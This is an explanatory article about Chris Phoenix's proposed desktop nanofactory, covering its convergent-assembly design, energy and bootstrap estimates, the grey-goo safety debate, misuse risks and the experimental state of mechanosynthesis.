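# The desktop nanofactory and its part in arguments about AI takeover

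## What is a desktop nanofactory, and how would Phoenix's design work?

A desktop nanofactory is a proposed machine, small enough to stand on a table, that would build solid objects by guiding molecules into place under computer control. Its products could include more nanofactories. No such machine has been built. The wider idea is called molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing. Some writers on artificial intelligence use it to argue that a superintelligent AI could overpower humanity.

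### Background

In a December 1959 talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), the physicist Richard Feynman imagined machine tools that make tools a quarter their size, which make still smaller ones, down to "a billion tiny factories" working in parallel. He also asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, and said he saw nothing in physics to forbid it.

Eric Drexler's *Molecular engineering* (1981) proposed building up from molecules. Cells already contain machinery with every atom in a definite place, and he argued that engineers could learn to design proteins, assemble them into simple molecular machines, and use those to build a second generation from stiffer material. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the assembler, a free-floating microscopic unit with its own fabricator, computer and means of navigation.

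By the time of his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler had moved the fabricators into fixed positions inside a factory. He later said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) that his earlier book tried to mark the limits of what is possible, while *Nanosystems* argued more conservatively for a narrower range of machines. The factory arrangement makes the parts simpler. Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the non-profit Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Rawstern in *All About Bootstrapping* (2003) that a fabricator inside a factory needs no computer of its own, since one computer can run several thousand of them.

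### Why one fabricator is not enough

In ordinary chemistry, heat jostles molecules in solution until some meet at the right angle and react. Mechanosynthesis would instead use a moving arm to carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on the workpiece and press it there until a bond forms. A fabricator, a programmable device a fraction of a micron across, would repeat this operation until it had built a small part. The part would usually be made of diamondoid, which is stiff, covalently bonded carbon that resembles diamond.

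Enzymes do something similar, but each enzyme has its reaction built in. A fabricator works in a vacuum, where harsher chemistry is possible, and a computer controls which reaction it performs.

A single fabricator would be too slow to build large objects. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to finish that gram. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) therefore took the fabricator as given and asked how to get from there to something a person could pick up. Drexler and others had already sketched nanofactories, but none of them had worked out the control, power supply and handling of parts in enough detail to estimate a factory's weight or speed.

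### From a 200-nanometre block to a ten-centimetre cube

In Phoenix's design, each fabricator is about 200 nanometres wide and builds one block of its own size per production cycle. Phoenix chose this size for convenience. A block that big can hold a simple processor, a microwatt's worth of electric motors, or another fabricator, but it is small enough to be built in hours and to survive background radiation for a useful time.

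Eight blocks then join into one block twice as wide, eight of those join into one twice as wide again, and so on. This process is called convergent assembly. After nineteen doublings, the width has grown from 200 nanometres to 10.5 centimetres, and the finished cube contains 8¹⁹, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, of the original blocks.

The factory has two basic layouts, one for the production modules and one for the larger stages that assemble their output. A production module is a box roughly 16 microns across. Fabricators line two facing walls, small gantry cranes work in the space between, and one computer controls them all. Each module turns up to 8,192 blocks into two larger ones, each 3.2 microns wide. Modules stack on either side of a central tube, where bigger cranes join the blocks and pass them along. Those stacks sit on either side of a bigger tube, and the pattern repeats up to table size.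 An engineer would have to design each size of stage only once, and many of the sizes have nearly the same design.

All this depends on a joint that locks when a simple crane brings two blocks together. Bare diamond surfaces might fuse seamlessly when pressed together, but nobody had demonstrated it, so Phoenix designed a mechanical snap joint. Small triangular ridges cover each face of a block and fit between the ridges of the facing block. As the faces close, van der Waals attraction, the weak pull between any two surfaces that nearly touch, splits each ridge down the middle and draws the halves sideways into undercuts on the neighbouring ridges. The same attraction then pulls a sliver of diamond, called a shim, into the gap, which locks the halves apart. Undoing the joint would require crushing solid diamond or breaking at least half the ridges at once. Phoenix estimates that the joint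 is 47% as strong as solid diamond with the smallest ridges and 68% as strong with taller ones.

Products would be made as cubes, but hinges and unfastened joints would let them open out like a pop-up book after assembly. The factory would rely on this to copy itself, because it is about 300 times the volume of anything it can make in one cycle. Most of that volume is empty, and Phoenix thought a folded factory could fit into about 3.5 litres, the output of three cycles.

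Control follows the same branching layout. A central computer expands a compressed design file and broadcasts the same stream of instructions to every module. Each module's computer uses its position in the factory to calculate which part of the product it must supply, then passes on the relevant instructions. Modules never exchange messages, and fabricators making the same type of block make the same motions at the same time. The design uses very little sensing or feedback and relies on every motion having a predictable result. Phoenix estimated that the design file for a whole nanofactory would be around 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte at worst.

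Radiation will inevitably break some of the machinery. Phoenix used Drexler's estimate that a cubic micron of delicate parts has up to a 3% chance of damage in a year, which comes to 0.024% a year for a single fabricator. With more than 10¹⁷ fabricators, about ten billion would fail, or spoil their block, in every three-hour cycle.

His remedy is to install nine units for every eight needed at each of the four lowest levels. Each wall of a module then holds 9⁴ = 6,561 fabricators, of which 4,096 work at any time. When one fails, the module shuts it down and a neighbour builds the missing block. The spares add about 60% to the mass of the fabricators, and each extra level of sparing very roughly doubles the number of zeros in the probability of failure. Phoenix provided no spares above the 3.2-micron level because he assumed that machinery of that size could withstand a hit.

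### Mass, energy and heat

A solid block holds about 1.4 billion atoms, so a full cube holds about 2 × 10²⁶ and weighs 4 kilograms. Each fabricator must place about 130,000 atoms a second to finish its block in three hours.

The three-hour cycle time is the least certain number in the design, and Phoenix himself called it "plausible, though not defensible". He started from an assembler that Ralph Merkle, another molecular-manufacturing theorist, had described in 1999. Merkle calculated 28 hours for a billion atoms because the assembler had to send pressure pulses through a fluid, which limited its speed. Without that limit, Merkle thought, the mechanism could run ten times faster, which gives about three hours. (For 1.4 billion atoms the same arithmetic gives nearly four, though Phoenix expected direct digital control to recover some of that time.) Merkle also told him that another tenfold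 speedup, to a cycle of about 15 minutes, "should work if you're careful", but Phoenix thought that was perhaps too aggressive.

The factory would measure roughly 1 × 1 × 0.5 metres and weigh an estimated 9.4 kilograms without coolant. The fabricators and computers account for 7 kilograms, the interior walls for 1, the cranes for 1, and the bracing and shell for the rest. The cooling channels take up 0.23 cubic metres, so if the coolant is about as dense as water, the factory would weigh more than 200 kilograms in operation.

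For energy, Phoenix worked in zeptojoules (1 zJ is 10⁻²¹ joules). He allowed around 4,000 zJ per atom for friction, 1,000 for the chemistry and 1,000 for computing, then rounded the total up to 10,000 to be safe. A kilogram of diamond has about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so:

10,000 zJ × 5 × 10²⁵ = 5 × 10⁸ joules, or about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

Making 4 kilograms in three hours at that rate releases nearly 200 kilowatts of heat, about what a hundred electric kettles draw, inside a box that would fit under a desk. A fluid carrying tiny capsules of ice would take the heat away, flowing at somewhat under two litres a second. It would also bring in the dissolved feedstock, the simple purified chemicals that the fabricators build from. Refrigerating the fluid raises the total energy use to perhaps 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

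The friction figure is a guess, since nobody has a detailed fabricator to calculate it from. It also depends on a change to the drive mechanism. Earlier designs moved their arms with ratchets, which waste the energy of a compressed spring at every click. Phoenix replaced the ratchets with a bar that two pins alternately hold and advance, so the drive can recover most of the energy.

### From one fabricator to a factory

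Phoenix estimated in his overview that the factory could copy itself in as little as fifteen hours, or five cycles. His detailed calculation gives three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours, with two or three cycles to produce the mass and one more to replace blocks lost to radiation. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives twelve hours in its summary of the design. The fifteen-hour figure may come from Phoenix's estimate for making a factory of twice the size, which also has a lower figure of five cycles. The factory is only autoproductive, meaning that it can make another of itself when someone supplies instructions, materials and power, so its ability to copy itself need not lead to runaway replication.

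Phoenix's estimate of the time from the first fabricator to a full-size factory was the figure that drew attention. The method is repeated doubling, in which each device builds a successor with twice its capacity. The smallest devices need no spares or general-purpose computers, so a doubling takes them only two cycles. Devices larger than a few microns do need them, and each doubling takes at least five cycles.

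| Phase | Devices | Production cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One fabricator to 4,096 fabricators | 12 | 24 |
| First complete production module | 1 | 3 |
| One module to 2⁴⁴ modules (about 18 trillion) | 44 | at least 220 |
| Total | 57 | at least 247 |

Phoenix rounded this to about 60 devices and 250 to 300 cycles. At three hours a cycle, that is 31 to 38 days of continuous fabrication, so he gave a minimum of about 40 days. The total is proportional to the cycle time, so it would be ten months to a year at Merkle's original 28 hours and about three days at 15 minutes.

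Phoenix thought his calculation cast doubt on other writers' claim that engineers' need to test each new product and technique would keep molecular manufacturing from arriving suddenly. Once the first factory existed, it and its copies would go on making more. By his figures, a one-gigawatt power station could supply enough energy to make about 12,000 eight-kilogram factories a day, not counting the energy needed to produce the feedstock.

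The 40-day figure depends on two very large assumptions. The first is that somebody already has a reliable, programmable fabricator that can build things as complex as itself from dissolved feedstock. Phoenix did not specify the fabricator's chemistry, and whether anyone can build one is a separate question. The second is that all 57 later devices work the first time. Phoenix stated both assumptions openly, and his own forecast was more cautious. He told Rawstern that a crash programme could produce a fabricator in four or five years and a nanofactory "in another three months or so", about double his 40-day minimum. He also expected someone to have done it before 2015. In January 2015, Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within the next ten years, though a well-organised effort might produce one in that time.

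### An engineer's objections

In September 2004 an engineer who blogs as selenite0 published a critique of the paper. The engineer thought the basic design could be made to work, but that it would need a lot of supporting equipment and would not duplicate or bootstrap itself nearly as fast as advertised. Phoenix answered in the comments, and selenite0 replied a few days later.

They disagreed most concretely about power and cooling. Selenite0 had tried to minimize the equipment by running the factory off the existing grid. Phoenix replied that a 200-kilowatt machine "will not use a three-prong plug", that large numbers of factories would need new sources of power such as solar collectors, and that the coolant would circulate through "a rather large cooling plant". He had not calculated the plant's mass, but he expected the type of cooler he had in mind to be thin. Selenite0 thought this made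 the problem worse, because a new factory is useless without its power supply and cooler. The duplication time must therefore include the time to build them, which may well be most of the total.

Selenite0 has the stronger argument here, at least about copying. On Phoenix's own figures for desert sunlight and conversion efficiency, a single factory at full speed needs about 2,000 square metres of solar collector, not counting power for refrigeration. The objection weakens the 40-day estimate much less, because that estimate ends with one factory, and its builders could buy the large electrical connection and industrial chiller it needs.

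The paper allows a few seconds for moving blocks through all nineteen assembly stages. Selenite0's estimate was far longer, but Phoenix objected that it assumed only one crane in each tube. He had meant a crane at every inlet, each passing finished blocks to the next so that they all move in parallel. Selenite0 redid the calculation and got 23 minutes. This correction looks right, and it has little effect on the bootstrap, adding less than five days over 300 cycles, though it would rule out the 15-minute cycle.

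Faults are a harder problem. Phoenix held that routine mechanical breakdowns could come only from chemical bonds snapping under low strain, which is extremely unlikely, or from sloppy automation, which engineers can debug. Selenite0, an engineer, expected trouble from contaminants in the feedstock, reactive molecules leaking into the vacuum, and fragments breaking off experimental products. Selenite0 wrote that a reliable machine has to cope with errors after they happen, because nobody can prevent them all. Phoenix's design has a gap in this respect, since its spares protect the four lowest levels against radiation, but he conceded in the paper that a failed joint higher up would probably jam the factory. He argued that such failures would be negligibly rare because the blocks are rigid and the ridges keep misaligned faces from joining. That argument does not cover a loose fragment in one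 of the upper tubes.

They also disagreed about how useful the first self-copying factory would be. Phoenix thought that closing the last 1% of the loop, so that the system makes all of its own parts automatically, would cut the cost of each manufactured feature at least a thousandfold. Selenite0 thought the first such machine would copy itself slowly and make products that could not compete with those of specialised factories. Selenite0 called it "an existence proof, not a transformative device", and expected useful versions to follow after a good deal of learning.

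Phoenix expected engineers to model the fabricator well enough to design the rest of the factory before the fabricator existed, with generous margins wherever they were unsure. Selenite0, an engineer, answered that the biggest problems in a new technology are always "unknown unknowns", which simulations cannot reveal. A week of debugging for each of the 57 devices would add more than a year to Phoenix's 40 days. Phoenix's best counterargument, given in his paper, is that most of the 57 are larger arrangements of parts that already work, so a fault that engineers fix at one size should stay fixed at the next. That is reasonable for the 44 doublings that stack identical modules. It is much less convincing for the first dozen devices, because nearly everything in them would be new and engineers would have to wire them up and inspect them under a microscope.

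## Why did Phoenix and Drexler say a nanofactory could not run out of control?

Phoenix's factory could copy itself in about half a day, and each copy could do the same. Phoenix and Drexler discussed what would stop this process in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a four-page opinion article published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004. They argued that every round of copying would depend on someone outside the factory, and that engineers would have good practical reasons to keep it that way.

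### The fear they were answering

The assemblers in *Engines of Creation* were microscopic robots that were supposed to work in swarms. One alone could build almost nothing, so a useful project would need trillions, and the obvious way to get that many was to let each one copy itself. Drexler warned in the book that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", which is known as the grey goo scenario.

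Runaway replication would be fast because the number of replicators keeps doubling. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006), in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, assumed a replicator that copies itself every 100 seconds and calculated that 113 doublings, or about three hours, would convert all the Earth's biomass. (His figures for the atoms involved imply 130 doublings, which would take less than half an hour longer.) He expected the destruction to take weeks to circle the globe, however, because tiny machines travel slowly. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, had already identified other limits, including waste heat and the supply of energy and of particular chemical elements.

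*Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, traces the early interest in self-replication to his 1981 paper, which took biology as its model. By 1992, long before most people noticed, he had replaced the swarm of self-replicating machines with a factory. When the 2004 article came out, Rincon (2004), in *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, told BBC readers that Drexler had "backed away from his famous claim". This was only half right, because Drexler had abandoned the design but still held that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators.

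Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that leaving out the risks would have been irresponsible, but that he should have picked a less catchy name than "grey goo". He also wished he had started describing a bulky desktop machine sooner, one with "a fan, small rubber feet" and no more mobility than a printer. Drexler (2008), in *No gooey nonsense*, went further and called the runaway scenarios "popular fantasies" that grew out of "a few quite different statements" in his book. That is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1986 about reducing the biosphere to dust.

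### The argument

The case in the 2004 article has four premises:

1. To run out of control, a machine would have to carry a description of itself, live on materials it finds in nature, and move around to reach them.
2. A nanofactory needs none of these abilities, and each would make it more complicated and less productive.
3. The simpler devices that engineers would build on the way to a nanofactory do not need them either.
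4. Nobody could add them all by mistake, because each is a difficult engineering project.

It follows that people could develop and use nanofactories without creating grey goo by accident.

Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanofactory could not run out of control because it would be autoproductive, not self-replicating. A blacksmith's hammer, tongs and anvil are autoproductive, because the smith can use them to make another set of tools but must supply the knowledge, iron and effort. A rabbit is a self-replicator, because it carries its own instructions and finds its own food.

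Phoenix had designed his nanofactory to duplicate itself, and the "exponential" in the 2004 article's title refers to this kind of growth. If every owner orders a second factory, the number of factories doubles, but no factory would start on the next copy without a new order. Readers sometimes mistakenly take the article to mean that a nanofactory cannot be copied, perhaps because its abstract calls self-replication "unnecessary".

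A free replicator would have to carry its whole blueprint and a computer to interpret it, and memory takes up room. Even at one atom per bit, storing Phoenix's 100-gigabyte design file for a complete factory would take more than 500 times as many atoms as a single fabricator contains. A replicator's blueprint would be shorter, but every copy would have to include it. Fabricators that share a computer don't each need to carry a blueprint, so they can be smaller and quicker to build. The need to store a blueprint is a much weaker barrier for the factory as a whole, since its owner could easily store the factory's blueprint in the central computer.

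A machine that fed on living matter would need the chemistry to break down many different molecules into something its fabricators could use, and a way to extract energy from them. A nanofactory needs neither because it runs on purified feedstock and an outside power supply. Phoenix and Mike Treder, the executive director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wrote a chapter on these risks for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Judging by the price of gases such as acetylene and ammonia, they thought feedstock might add only a few dollars per kilogram to the cost of a product. At that price, a manufacturer has little reason to build a machine that can digest living matter.

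Free-floating assemblers would have to find their way around the product as they built it. A fabricator fixed to a factory wall doesn't need to move or navigate, and it runs on the factory's power. The Foresight Institute compared a fabricator removed from its factory to a light bulb pulled out of its socket.

Phoenix and Drexler added that these systems need not be able to mutate. In living things, offspring inherit copying errors, and an occasional error helps them survive. A new factory would take its design from a file, so damage to the machinery of one factory would not change the design used for the next.

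The need for outside supplies is less of a safeguard than it appears. In their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Phoenix and Treder suggested that nanofactories could probably build solar collectors and feedstock plants. They speculated that a factory and its infrastructure might then double in as little as a few days. Such an installation would gather its own energy and raw materials, and would mainly need outside instructions to continue. Its safety would therefore depend on the person, government or AI system giving those instructions.

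### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The argument about accidents is a good one. An accident would have to produce a machine small enough to spread that also had a working blueprint, a way to break down raw materials and a means of travel. But this argument shows only that there is a safe way to do molecular manufacturing. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) made a stronger claim, that molecular manufacturing "poses no risk of producing gray goo by accident at any point". That is true only if everybody uses the safe method, because somebody who built free-floating assemblers could still have the accident that Drexler described in 1986.

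Phoenix and Drexler did not deny that somebody could build a replicator on purpose. In the Institute of Physics press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Phoenix said that runaway replication would take "a deliberate and difficult engineering process". Their article proposed banning anything that resembled a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, but they thought people would have little incentive to build one. Two essays in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* challenged them on this in 2006.

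Freitas (2006) pointed out in *Molecular Manufacturing* that somebody may build a machine even if it is inefficient and unnecessary. He agreed with the ban, and noted that he had called for a moratorium in 2000, but he thought a ban would also need monitoring and ready defences because some people would break it. He quoted a warning from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that hobbyists might release replicators for the same reasons that people release computer viruses. Many people who release viruses download them because they cannot write their own. This is a serious problem for the claim that difficulty offers protection. A replicator may be very hard to design, but once somebody had published a working design, anyone with an unrestricted nanofactory could try to make it.

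Kurzweil accepted that factories would prevent accidents, but he thought a determined adversary could get around the safeguards. He also disputed the claim that no one would have an incentive to build replicators. He argued that armed forces might want them, and that defenders would too, because a "nanotechnology immune system" would eventually have to replicate to keep up with an attack. Freitas had told him that surveillance should be enough if non-replicating factories were ready to make non-replicating defenders. Kurzweil agreed only for the early stages, because he expected the variety of machines to become too great once strong AI merged with nanotechnology.

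Phoenix and Treder's chapter contains an argument that supports Freitas. They assume that a cleanup robot spends nearly all its time searching, so that it finds replicators twice as often when there are twice as many. Suppose there are *n* replicators growing at a rate *g*, and *r* robots that each destroy them at a rate *kn*. Then:

d*n*/d*t* = (*g* − *kr*)*n*

The infestation shrinks whenever *kr* is greater than *g*, however large *n* is, so a fixed number of robots can defeat a population that would otherwise grow exponentially. That number might have to be enormous, though. If the replicators doubled every 100 seconds, the robots would have to catch each one within about 144 seconds on average. The assumption about searching would also fail in a dense infestation, where destroying the replicators takes longer than finding them.

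Kurzweil described an attack that would make defense even harder. The replicators would spread around the world for several weeks, too sparse to notice, and then multiply everywhere at once, finishing in about 90 minutes. Freitas's answer seems to show that the defenders need not replicate, but somebody would have to build and deploy them before the attack began. Phoenix and Treder thought that cleaning up an outbreak would probably be impossible with the technology of 2008, and perhaps even with molecular manufacturing.

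### The dangers they ranked higher

Phoenix and Drexler wanted to treat the whole subject as a matter of military competition and arms control. Weapons that do not replicate would be easier to build than grey goo, and governments would be more willing to pay for them.

Phoenix and Treder gave examples of possible weapons in the book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. An uncrewed aircraft might release thousands of tiny aircraft that seek out targets together, and a briefcase full of small weapons might kill much of an unprotected stadium crowd. These were guesses, since nobody seemed to have published a detailed study. They also expected writing the control software to take far more work than designing the hardware.

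They doubted that deterrence would work as it had in the Cold War. Nuclear weapons are slow and expensive to develop, so it is relatively easy to see who is trying, and only two main powers had to reach a balance. Nanofactories would be cheap and easy to hide, so many states could join the race. A "starter" factory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum, and could then build larger ones. Drexler's description of a bulky machine with rubber feet is a fair answer to the fear that a factory might move on its own, but it is misleading about how easily people could move the technology.

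Phoenix and Treder thought a lead of a few months might be decisive because production could grow so fast. A state that believed it was ahead would be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up, and the winner might end up as a global dictator. Countries that could make all their own goods would also trade less, so they would have less to lose by fighting. Phoenix and Treder judged that either a global war or domination by governments with this technology was likely before the end of the century. They acknowledged that Mark Gubrud, who wrote about nanotechnology and security in 1997, expected development to be too even for anyone to gain a clear lead. They also warned that their argument could provoke needless attacks if it was wrong but people believed it.

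The economic danger was that nanofactories and cheap robots could together replace almost all jobs in manufacturing, extraction and transport. If this happened quickly, many people would have no economic role, and Phoenix and Treder thought that would make them easier to oppress.

All of this assumes that the technology is developed, which they thought might happen before 2020. They thought a delay until 2040 or 2050 would reduce its impact, because other technologies would offer many of the same advantages by then, but they did not consider such a long delay plausible.

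### A factory with restricted designs

In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder had proposed a way to distribute nanofactories widely without letting their owners make whatever they liked. Each household could have a sealed factory about the size of a microwave oven. It would build only approved products, which could include another factory with the same restrictions.

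The simplest version of the factory would have a fixed set of designs built in. Phoenix and Treder preferred a factory that needed a central controller's permission before every job. Each approved design would carry a cryptographic signature, a code that the factory can check but an outsider cannot forge, and the factory would reject any file without one. The factory would also report attempts to open it, and could permanently disable itself if anyone disconnected it. A design could also carry its own conditions, such as allowing only doctors to order certain medical tools.

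Inventors would work with ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms. Some blocks would contain a motor or a computer, but none would contain the machinery for mechanosynthesis. Inventors could still combine the blocks into almost any product except a new kind of nanofactory. Software would check each design for stored energy, power and computing capacity, and people would review the risky ones.

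Phoenix and Treder wanted these factories to be widely available because they thought scarcity would be dangerous. People who could not get the benefits legally would turn to a black market or develop their own factory, and a second development project would be easier than the first.

A single breach could defeat the controls. Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that anyone who got one factory to make an unapproved product could use that factory to build an unrestricted one and distribute copies. They still thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable". Kurzweil, writing about similar safeguards for replicators, pointed to how easily people had broken the copy protection on music files. A permanent connection would let the controller shut down a factory model as soon as somebody found a flaw in it, but not an unrestricted copy already in use.

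The controller would also be a problem, because whoever ran it would know where every factory was, decide what each could make, and be able to switch them all off. Phoenix and Treder left the design of that institution to later papers, and by 2008 they ranked domination by governments as one of the two greatest dangers. Their 2008 chapter suggested a more modest arrangement in which civilians would not get nanofactories, only machines that assemble ready-made blocks. Neither arrangement would restrain a government that had developed its own nanofactory.

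## Is a nanofactory physically possible?

Phoenix left the fabricator's chemistry unspecified, and most of the argument about feasibility is about that chemistry. People often conflate three claims: that no law of physics forbids a nanofactory, that somebody has a design that would work, and that there is a practical way to build the first fabricator. An objection can refute one of these without refuting the others.

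The general claim that molecular machines can build things from instructions is easy to accept, because ribosomes do this in every living cell. They join amino acids in the order given by RNA. But ribosomes work in water and make flexible chains, so they do not show that a dry machine made of diamondoid could make more diamondoid.

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckyballs, made the best-known objection to the physics. In a *Scientific American* essay of September 2001, he imagined a tiny robot putting atoms in place one at a time. In an ordinary reaction, he wrote, five to fifteen atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. The robot would need an arm to control each atom, and the arms would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also thought the atom being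 moved would often stay bonded to the arm, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem. He considered both problems fundamental.

Drexler and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. An enzyme holds two molecules in the right position, and their atoms rearrange themselves without the enzyme gripping each one. A fabricator would likewise need only one reactive molecule on the end of an arm.

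Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes work without fingers, but he said that they need water, and that water-based chemistry could never make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his non-biological machines would bring molecules together mechanically, without a solvent, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended.

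Drexler was right about the fingers, because Smalley had attacked a device that nobody had designed. Smalley's argument that enzymes need water was also weak, since Alexander Klibanov and a colleague had shown in 1984 that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. His last point was better. An enzyme surrounds its target with a pocket that evolution has shaped for one reaction, and a molecule on the end of a rod gives much less control. Calculations and experiments have to show whether that is enough for each reaction.

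### Heat, sticky surfaces and unstable parts

The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), doubted that Drexler's designs would work, though he did not claim that physics forbids nanofactories. Cells use floppy molecules that take advantage of random motion and stickiness, while the rigid parts in Drexler's machines would have to resist both. Jones developed these objections in a 2005 blog post on six challenges for molecular nanotechnology and in a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*.

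Heat makes every part of a machine vibrate, even in a vacuum. Drexler's reply in *Nanosystems* was to make the arm stiff. If the tip of an arm has stiffness *k*ₛ, its typical sideways wobble at temperature *T* is

σ = √(*k*_B*T* / *k*ₛ),

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a wobble of about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. That is probably accurate enough for many reactions. At 0.1 newtons per metre, however, the wobble would be 0.2 nanometres, and the tip could easily hit the wrong atom. So heat doesn't rule out the idea, but it sets a demanding target for an arm with several joints, since each joint adds some flexibility.

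Surface forces such as van der Waals attraction, which Phoenix used to close his joints, are a problem because nearly every atom in such a small part is close to a surface. The usual reply is that the attraction pulls parts together but doesn't necessarily stop them from sliding, as long as their atoms do not interlock. This is a reasonable answer for parts the machine already holds in place. But a stray molecule would stick too, and Jones asked how a factory could take in feedstock without letting contaminants into its vacuum. Selenite0 had raised much the same worry about Phoenix's design.

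Jones also questioned whether small diamondoid parts would keep their shape. Atoms on a bare diamond surface have unused bonds and can rearrange into something more like graphite. To prevent this, proponents would cap the surface with hydrogen. Capping works for some shapes, such as adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms that is stable enough to occur naturally in petroleum. It is less clear that capping would work for a strained part such as a tiny bearing, or for a half-built part that must have bare sites where the next atoms will go.

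### The 2006 review

The US Congress asked the National Research Council to review the national nanotechnology programme, and the council published its report, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. The council doubted that simple self-assembly could make complex products in large quantities, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. In passages quoted in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it wrote that people had calculated theoretical efficiencies for molecular manufacturing systems, but that it knew of no "verifiable results of experimentation" that would support reliable predictions. It recommended experiments to produce such results.

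In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler calls the reviewers' recommendations favourable and says they ran counter to the politics of federal science at the time. The reviewers favoured funding research, but they concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the technology would work. Open Philanthropy likewise found little consensus on whether it is feasible, or when, if ever, anyone might develop it.

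### A set of tools on paper

The Nanofactory Collaboration was a loose network of researchers that grew out of work by Freitas and Merkle in 2000. Its main theoretical result was a set of nine molecular tools for building diamond, which Freitas and Merkle published in 2008 after three years of calculation.

Each tool is a small molecule with one reactive spot. Seven of the nine are adamantane cages with a change at one corner, according to *A six degree of freedom nanomanipulator design based on carbon nanotube bundles* (2010). One tool pulls a hydrogen atom off the workpiece to expose a bonding site, others add carbon there, and another puts hydrogen back. Freitas and Merkle worked out 65 sequences of reactions for making diamond, graphene and the tools, including the steps that recharge a tool after use. They also calculated the energies of the unwanted side reactions they thought plausible,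 using density functional theory, a standard approximate method for modelling electrons in molecules.

This is a serious answer to Smalley's last point, since it names particular reactions and estimates whether each would work as intended. But Freitas and Merkle expected high reliability only at about 80 kelvin, or −193 °C, and moderate reliability at room temperature. Phoenix's factory, with melting ice in its coolant, would run much nearer to room temperature. Besides these reactions, a fabricator would also need an arm to move the tools, a motor to drive the arm and a way to swap one tool for another.

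### From silicon atoms to a failed transfer

By then, experimenters had already broken and remade strong bonds by mechanical force alone. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip, on silicon at 78 kelvin. They removed a chosen silicon atom by pressing gently with the tip, and also put one back into the gap.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, set out to test diamond mechanosynthesis. The Nanofactory Collaboration reported that, after discussions with Freitas, he had won a five-year British government grant of £1.53 million, starting in October 2008. His group worked on silicon. In an interview covered by the Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)*, he described silicon as much easier than diamond.

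Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, review two decades of the Nottingham group's work. Atoms on one kind of silicon surface form tilted pairs, with one atom higher than the other. At about 5 kelvin, the group could reverse the tilt by pulling with a microscope's tip, with no voltage applied. But in hundreds of attempts on the surface's normal pattern, they never flipped one pair without also flipping a neighbour. They also tried and failed to move a hydrogen atom from the tip to a bare silicon site, which two other groups later managed to do.

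Much of the trouble came from the tip. Microscopists rarely know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and touching the surface often rearranges them. When the Nottingham group recently tried to drop copper atoms from a tip one by one, they rarely got a reliable run of single atoms, and the tip often released a small cluster instead.

### Carbon on silicon

The Nanofactory Collaboration's site now says that its goal "was" to design and ultimately build a working nanofactory. Its published timetable had the first three of four stages finished by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the group's publications and found that all seemed to be theoretical or computational. The site presents Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* as a 2025 publication, but the document is dated "2008/2025",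 so they probably wrote most of it long before 2025.

Freitas and Merkle have since moved beyond theory. Both co-wrote three papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's method, which avoids the problem of the unknown tip by swapping the usual positions of tool and workpiece. The microscope's moving probe ends in a flat silicon surface, which is the workpiece. The tools are identical molecules standing on a second silicon surface below it. Each molecule is tall and sharp enough to image the workpiece and can then react with it.

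The main tool is an adamantane cage on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top corner. A pair of carbon atoms is attached to the germanium, and an iodine atom keeps the pair from reacting too soon. The operator removes the iodine with a voltage, lines the molecule up with the chosen site and sets the voltage to zero. The probe then moves towards the molecule and back, going 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) closer each time, until the image changes. In a successful placement, the carbon pair bonds to the silicon, and its bond to the germanium breaks as the probe pulls away.

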